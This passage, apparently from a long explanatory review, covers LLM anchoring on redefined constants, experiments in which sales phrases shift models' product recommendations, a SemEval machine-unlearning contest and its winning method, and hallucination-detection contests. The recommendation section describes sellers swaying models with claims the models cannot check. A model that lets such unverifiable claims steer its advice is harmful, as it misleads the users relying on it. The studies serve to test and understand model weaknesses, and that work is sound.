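| Mistral Large (123B) | 33% | 53% | 67% | 47% | 73% |

Model size made the clearest difference on questions that needed several steps. Some of these questions are ambiguous. Redefining π doesn't change the size of the Earth, and the question about its surface area never mentions π. An answer of 510 million km² may be based on a reasonable reading of the question as one about the real planet.

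The way the researchers counted anchoring also affects the comparison, because a response could count as anchored only if the model had already been able to give the usual answer. Larger models can probably answer more of the hard questions correctly, so they have more opportunities to anchor.

Stringli and colleagues checked whether the models had understood the task. On the two easier levels, models that knew more of the usual answers did not anchor more, and in some cases anchored less. The researchers conclude that the models understood the redefinitions and that poor prompts were not to blame. That conclusion is reasonable for the easier levels, but the pattern reversed on the hardest level, where the wording is least clear.

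The first-digit questions are a fairer test because they name the constant. With swapped constants, Mistral Large anchored on 67% of them (ten questions) and Mistral-7B on 33% (five). Among the Llama models, anchoring didn't rise steadily with size on these questions, and the largest model anchored least on simple sums with swapped constants. Larger models therefore anchor more only in some model families and on some questions.

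Earlier work found a similar effect with a simple question. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefined π as 462 and asked models for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. In every model family tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. In *The Larger they are, the Harder they Fail*, Miceli Barone, Barez and colleagues swapped the names of standard Python functions. Models failed to write correct code with the swapped names, and some grew more confident in their wrong predictions as they got larger.

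The most likely explanation for the result for 462 is habit. The model has seen the usual value of π so often that it overrides the instruction. Unclear wording can't easily explain the result, and neither can a lack of reasoning ability, because reading the first digit of a number takes almost none. Such habits matter in practice because people often give models documents containing facts that are newer than the models' training data.

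Related tests suggest that newer models still have this problem. *ABench-Physics* (2025) changed the numbers in physics problems without redefining anything, and accuracy fell by 22.5% on average across four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did best on the original problems. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, handled the changes better than those trained only on example answers.

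*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without extended reasoning rejected. The reasoning models sometimes filled in the missing part of a definition themselves, or noticed the problem and then dismissed it. These cases show that reasoning doesn't always correct a strong prior belief. They don't show that reasoning does harm overall, because the researchers selected them for having gone wrong.

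### Sales language and recommendations

Another experiment tested whether sales phrases that exploit people's mental shortcuts also affect which products a language model recommends. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025), with Lymperaiou as third author, changed only the sales language and kept the facts about each product the same.

The researchers gave models lists of ten invented coffee machines, cameras or books and asked for suggestions. In each test they changed the description of one product, for example to say that thousands of people had bought it or that only a few were left. In some tests marketing experts added a single sentence. In others Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the whole description and paraphrased the other nine so that the changed product would not stand out by its style. The researchers shuffled the products and ran each experiment 100 times. They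 tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and three sizes of Llama, and also used real products from Amazon.

Four techniques consistently affected how all five models recommended coffee machines and cameras. Claims of popularity and discounts led models to recommend a product more often, rank it higher or both. Claims of scarcity and exclusivity had the opposite effect, cutting recommendations by 30% and 45% respectively, even though sellers use both to attract human buyers. Other techniques, such as comparing a product with a worse one, had mixed effects.

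The largest reported effect is a 334% increase in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recommendations after a claim of popularity. The gains were about 11 percentage points for coffee machines and 14 for cameras, so Claude had rarely recommended these products before. These figures are averages over only the products with a statistically significant change, which for Claude were five of the ten coffee machines and six of the ten cameras.

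These results show that a seller can influence a model's recommendations with claims the model can't check. They are weaker evidence that models share human biases, because popularity and a lower price are sensible reasons to recommend a product, and low stock or restricted access are sensible reasons not to. The scarcity result is also the opposite of what marketers expect in people. A model could be reasoning well but relying too heavily on the seller's claims.

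The researchers also tried telling the models to be unbiased and to focus on the product's features, without mentioning any specific technique. They conclude that it is hard to defend against the most influential phrases this way. BiasBeware's *When words nudge decisions*, an undated follow-up on Lymperaiou's website, also reports that general warnings in the prompt were not enough. In its pilot study, four trained people agreed completely on which technique each description used, but these were the most obvious examples, and people can recognise a sales technique and still be influenced by it.

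Independent researchers have since found similar weaknesses in AI agents. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* introduces a test covering online shopping, recruitment and reviewing research papers, and concludes that biases can easily sway the agents' choices.

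## How did her team make a language model forget, and how does it detect invented output?

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, including private details and copyrighted text, and later reproduce them. Developers often discover this only after training. People may also ask a developer to delete their data, for instance under the right to be forgotten in European data protection law. The developer could remove the data and retrain the model, but doing so after every request would be too expensive, as Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues point out in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025).

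Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer reproduces chosen training data, and it takes less computation than retraining the model without that data. The developer supplies a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. In 2025 Lymperaiou and five colleagues won a SemEval contest on unlearning. Iraklis Premptis was the first author of their paper.

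### The contest

Ramakrishna and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built the contest from three kinds of document:

- 393 short stories written by a language model
- 405 biographies of invented people, with made-up phone numbers, addresses and US Social Security numbers
- 589 real biographies from Wikipedia

Real books would have made a poor test because a model that had forgotten the Harry Potter novels could still have learned their plots from Wikipedia or social media. The organisers put about half of the documents in the forget set and half in the retain set. They then fine-tuned two versions of the open model OLMo, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, to memorise all the documents.

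Teams submitted code rather than finished models. The organisers ran it on documents the teams had not seen, with eight GPUs (the processors that train most models) and a one-hour limit. A team with access to those documents could have cheated by training a fresh copy of OLMo on the retain set alone.

The final score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

Final = (T + M + U) / 3

**T** measures forgetting and retention. The organisers gave the model the start of each document and compared its continuation with the original using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. They also asked questions about the documents and counted exact answers. Two tests on three kinds of document in two sets give 12 scores. Forget scores are subtracted from 1, so higher is always better. T is the harmonic mean of the 12 scores, which is zero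 if any of them is zero.

**M** measures traces of the forgotten text. Models usually predict text from their training data better than new text, and a membership inference attack uses this difference to guess what the training data contained. The AUC is the chance that the attack rates a Wikipedia biography from the forget set as more likely to be training data than a similar one the model was never trained on. The ideal is 0.5, so M = 1 − 2 × |AUC − 0.5|. An AUC near 1 means the model has forgotten too little, while an AUC near 0 means it predicts the forgotten text suspiciously badly.

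**U** is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The larger model scored 0.494 before unlearning, and the organisers disqualified any entry that lowered this score below 0.371.

### How the winning method works

Training normally uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text. Gradient ascent reverses the steps, so the model gets worse at predicting the text. The loss can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can ruin the whole model.

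One remedy is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used this combination, known as gradient difference:

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Each term on the right is the average cross-entropy for that set. If the model gives the correct next word probability p, the cross-entropy for that word is −log p. Lowering L therefore makes the forget text less likely and the retain text more likely.

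The team's main addition was to work through the forget set in small chunks:

1. Split the forget set into separate chunks of 32 examples.
2. For every forget example in a chunk, take the next seven examples from the retain set. On reaching the end of the retain set, start again from the beginning.
3. Place each forget example directly before its seven retain examples.
4. Train on this mixture for five epochs (complete passes), using the loss above.
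5. Move to the next chunk with the updated model, resetting the learning rate, which controls the size of each step.

In an example with invented numbers, there are six forget examples (F1–F6) and five retain examples (R1–R5). Each chunk contains two forget examples, plus three retain examples for each forget example.

| Chunk | Training order |
|---|---|
| 1 | F1, R1, R2, R3, F2, R4, R5, R1 |
| 2 | F3, R2, R3, R4, F4, R5, R1, R2 |
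| 3 | F5, R3, R4, R5, F6, R1, R2, R3 |

The model meets each forget example in only one chunk but keeps returning to the retain examples.

The researchers also limited which parameters could change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a correction, called an adapter, made from two narrow matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + (α / r)BA

Here r is the width of the narrow matrices and α sets the strength of the correction. The team used r = 16 and α = 64. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

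They also tried training only the last few layers. On the public data, the best LoRA version had an average final score of 0.751 over three runs, compared with 0.712 for the best version that trained the last layers. Training the last layers tended to preserve more general knowledge, but its membership scores varied more from run to run.

### Results

The organisers ran four standard methods as baselines. Two were gradient ascent alone and gradient difference without chunks. KL regularisation adds a penalty to gradient ascent if the model's predictions on the retain set move away from the original ones. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a form of unlearning whose loss has a lower limit, which makes it more stable. These are the results for the larger model:

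| Entry | T (forget and retain) | M (membership) | U (general knowledge) | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |
| KL regularisation | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 |
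| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 |

AILS-NTUA beat second-placed ZJUKLAB only on the membership score (M), as ZJUKLAB did better on both other measures. ZJUKLAB's M of 0.048 could mean an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024, so the score alone doesn't show whether its model had forgotten too little or too much.

The limit on lost knowledge also decided the winner. SHA256 had a slightly higher final score, but its model did little better on MMLU than guessing among four options. A limit was necessary because gradient ascent ruined the model and still scored higher than the team in fourth place (0.376).

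AILS-NTUA also came first with the smaller model, scoring 0.688 to SHA256's 0.652. That model already scored near chance on MMLU before unlearning, so this result provides little evidence of whether the method preserves general knowledge.

Premptis and colleagues describe the balance between forgetting and retention as near-perfect. This fits the forget set, where all six scores were above 0.95. But on the retain set, continuations scored only 0.49 for stories and 0.56 for Wikipedia biographies, although the model had memorised both. Another leading entry scored 0.90 and 0.75. (The organisers list those figures under YNU, but they seem to have swapped the detailed scores of YNU and ZJUKLAB, because each set produces the other team's T.)

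### Which settings mattered?

The researchers tried chunks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 examples on the larger public dataset. Chunks of 32 worked best, and training on everything at once did clearly worse. Smaller chunks tended to work better on smaller datasets.

The evidence for using seven retain examples per forget example is weaker. The table compares single runs on the smaller public dataset, all with chunks of 32 and three epochs. The other settings determine the number of updates.

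| Forget : retain | Examples per update | Updates per epoch, per chunk | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.234 |
| 1 : 3 | 16 | 8 | 0.477 |
| 1 : 3 | 32 | 4 | 0.450 |
| 1 : 3 | 8 | 16 | 0.926 |
| 1 : 7 | 8 | 32 | 0.903 |

(The first two runs used α = 32, and the others used α = 64.)

Increasing the number of retain examples per forget example from one to three helped, but increasing it from three to seven did not. Using fewer examples per update made a bigger difference. Both changes that helped also gave the model more updates, which may explain much of the gain. Seven was partly a practical choice. Each of the eight GPUs handled one example at a time, so every update combined one forget example with seven retain examples.

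The number of epochs needed the most careful tuning. After four epochs per chunk the AUC was 0.94, which means the model still recognised the forget set. After seven it was 0.29, well below the ideal of 0.5. A developer with different data would probably have to tune the number again.

### Other ways to forget

Several rival teams changed the loss so that forgetting would slow down by itself. Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, minimised the reciprocal of the usual loss on the forget set. As the model gets worse at predicting the text, the reciprocal approaches zero, and further forgetting lowers it by less and less. They came fifth with the larger model.

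Other teams got better results with NPO than the baseline did. ZJUKLAB combined it with gradient difference and KL regularisation, trained two models with different settings, and merged them so that the one that forgot too much would offset the one that forgot too little. Bronec and Helcl (2025) used NPO with LoRA. A bug stopped their code early on the larger model, but they came third on the smaller one with a score of 0.586. Premptis and colleagues did not test NPO, so it is unknown whether their chunks would improve it.

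Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, used adaptive RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget text. They applied it to three layers and came fourth with both models. Their larger model kept almost all its general knowledge (0.485), but its T was only 0.387.

### Has the information left the model?

A good forget score shows that the model did not produce the text when tested, but the text might still be recoverable from its weights. LoRA freezes the original matrix W, so W still holds everything it held before. Bronec and Helcl used this during training, removing the adapter whenever they needed the original model's predictions. A developer who released W and the adapter separately would therefore also release the private text. Merging the adapter into the weights stops users from simply removing it, but doesn't prove that the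 information is gone.

An experiment Premptis and colleagues abandoned suggests that gradient ascent can hide text without erasing it. They alternated between gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. The ordinary training made the model better at predicting the forget set, even though it did not include those documents. In all three runs they report in detail, the final model could still reproduce most of the forget set. They attribute this to the retain set pulling the model back towards its starting point. The winning method trains on both sets together, so it may not have this problem.

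Later research raises the same doubt about unlearning in general. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi report in *RepSelect* that fine-tuning or a few examples in a prompt can easily reverse current methods. They think this happens because the methods alter representations that the forget and retain sets share. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several papers on whether unlearning really removes information, including *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*. In *LUNE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues also update only LoRA adapters, and they say they aim to "suppress (or replace)" knowledge.

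The SemEval organisers did not try to restore the text by further training, so it is unknown how well the winning model would resist this. Their membership test goes beyond the model's answers by using the probabilities the model gives to each text, but it was a single type of attack and covered only the Wikipedia biographies.

The forget scores also reward a model for forgetting too much. Premptis and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of OLMo on the retain set alone to see how a model trained without the forget set would behave. The comparison is imperfect for the Wikipedia biographies, which were already in OLMo's original training data. When asked for the birth date of Antoinette Gold, an invented person born on 9 August 1988, the retain-only model gave a plausible wrong date, 2 May 1980, while the unlearned model produced "252525252525".

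The fresh model's continuations of forget-set documents had an average ROUGE-L score of 0.32, because the biographies follow a standard pattern that the model could partly guess. The unlearned model's scores were close to zero. That counts as better forgetting in the contest, but gibberish after a particular name could reveal that someone had asked for that person's data to be deleted.

The gibberish also spread beyond the forget set. The unlearned model sometimes stopped partway through a retained biography and repeated the number 10, and it gave repetitive answers to most general queries. MMLU scores didn't reflect the extent of this damage, probably because a model can choose the right option without writing fluent text.

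Updating the model after each example fixed most of these failures. General knowledge rose slightly, from 0.495 to 0.519, although M was only 0.67. The researchers did not submit this version because it took too long.

The contest questions were also fairly simple, such as those about a person's name or date of birth. *MAAT*, a later paper, tested existing methods on "why" questions, which more often depend on several linked facts. None of those methods combined strong forgetting with strong retention.

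### Detecting hallucinations

A model that has lost a fact may make one up, which is called a hallucination. In one of the contest's stories, Kylen is an aspiring chef, but after unlearning, the model described Kylen as a scientist. Lymperaiou's team has used HalCECE to count hallucinations in image captions and has entered two SemEval contests on detecting them in text.

For the contest described in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*, Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 outputs from systems that translate, paraphrase or define words. Five people judged whether a reference text supported each output. The paper cites an earlier example in which a system paraphrased "I am not sure where my phone is" as a question about locating any Android mobile.

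Grigoriadou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2024 Task 6*, combined three classifiers by majority vote. The first was an existing hallucination detector, and the second was the same detector fine-tuned on 1,000 of the contest's examples. The third was a fine-tuned natural language inference model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. None of them needed access to the system that produced the text.

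The paper's abstract gives the combined system's accuracy as 77.8% when the source of the text was unknown and 79.9% when it was known. The best teams scored 84.7% and 81.3%, and the organisers' baseline scored 69.7% and 74.5%. However, the paper's detailed results list 77.8% as the score of the fine-tuned detector alone and 78.0% as that of the combined system. With a known source, the detector alone scored 79.5%. Adding voting therefore corrected only about three to six of the 1,500 test examples in each part, while training took 11 times as long (17 minutes instead of 92 seconds).

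No team could have come close to 100% accuracy, because the judges split three to two on about 30% of the examples. A system that got every other example right and guessed on these would be wrong about 15% of the time, which was the error rate of the best entry.

The 2025 contest covered 14 languages and asked teams to mark exactly which characters of a text were hallucinated. Karkani, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used prompting alone. They put each question and answer through Google Translate, then gave the original and the English version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with examples of the errors to look for. The system made three checks:

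- Claude looked for errors with Llama's own answer to the question as a comparison.
- Llama did the same with Claude's answer.
- Llama checked again without a comparison, in case Claude's answer was itself wrong.

The system estimated the probability of a hallucination as the share of checks that marked the passage. The main score is the number of characters that both the system and the human annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked, so 1 is a perfect match.

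| Language | Prompt with examples | With translation | With translation and comparison answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsi | 0.558 | 0.687 | 0.753 |
| Czech | 0.448 | 0.556 | 0.587 |
| Italian | 0.657 | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| German | 0.564 | 0.578 | 0.587 |
| Chinese | 0.304 | 0.378 | 0.419 |

The team came first in Farsi and Czech and second in Italian. The paper classes Farsi and Czech as low-resource languages, meaning that little training text is available for them. The winning score in Czech was only 0.587, so a high rank did not always mean high accuracy.

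Karkani and colleagues conclude that translation helps low-resource languages most. The gains were large in Farsi and Czech and tiny in German, but Italian, a high-resource language, gained more than Basque or Swedish. The first column of results comes from a single model, while the others combine two, so translation may not explain all of the improvement.

A separate comparison supports using an outside translator. In Farsi, the score was 0.75 with Google Translate, 0.52 when the language models translated and 0.50 with no translation. The paper reports that Google Translate was best in every language, but in Arabic the models' own translations scored slightly higher, at 0.61 against 0.58 for Google Translate.
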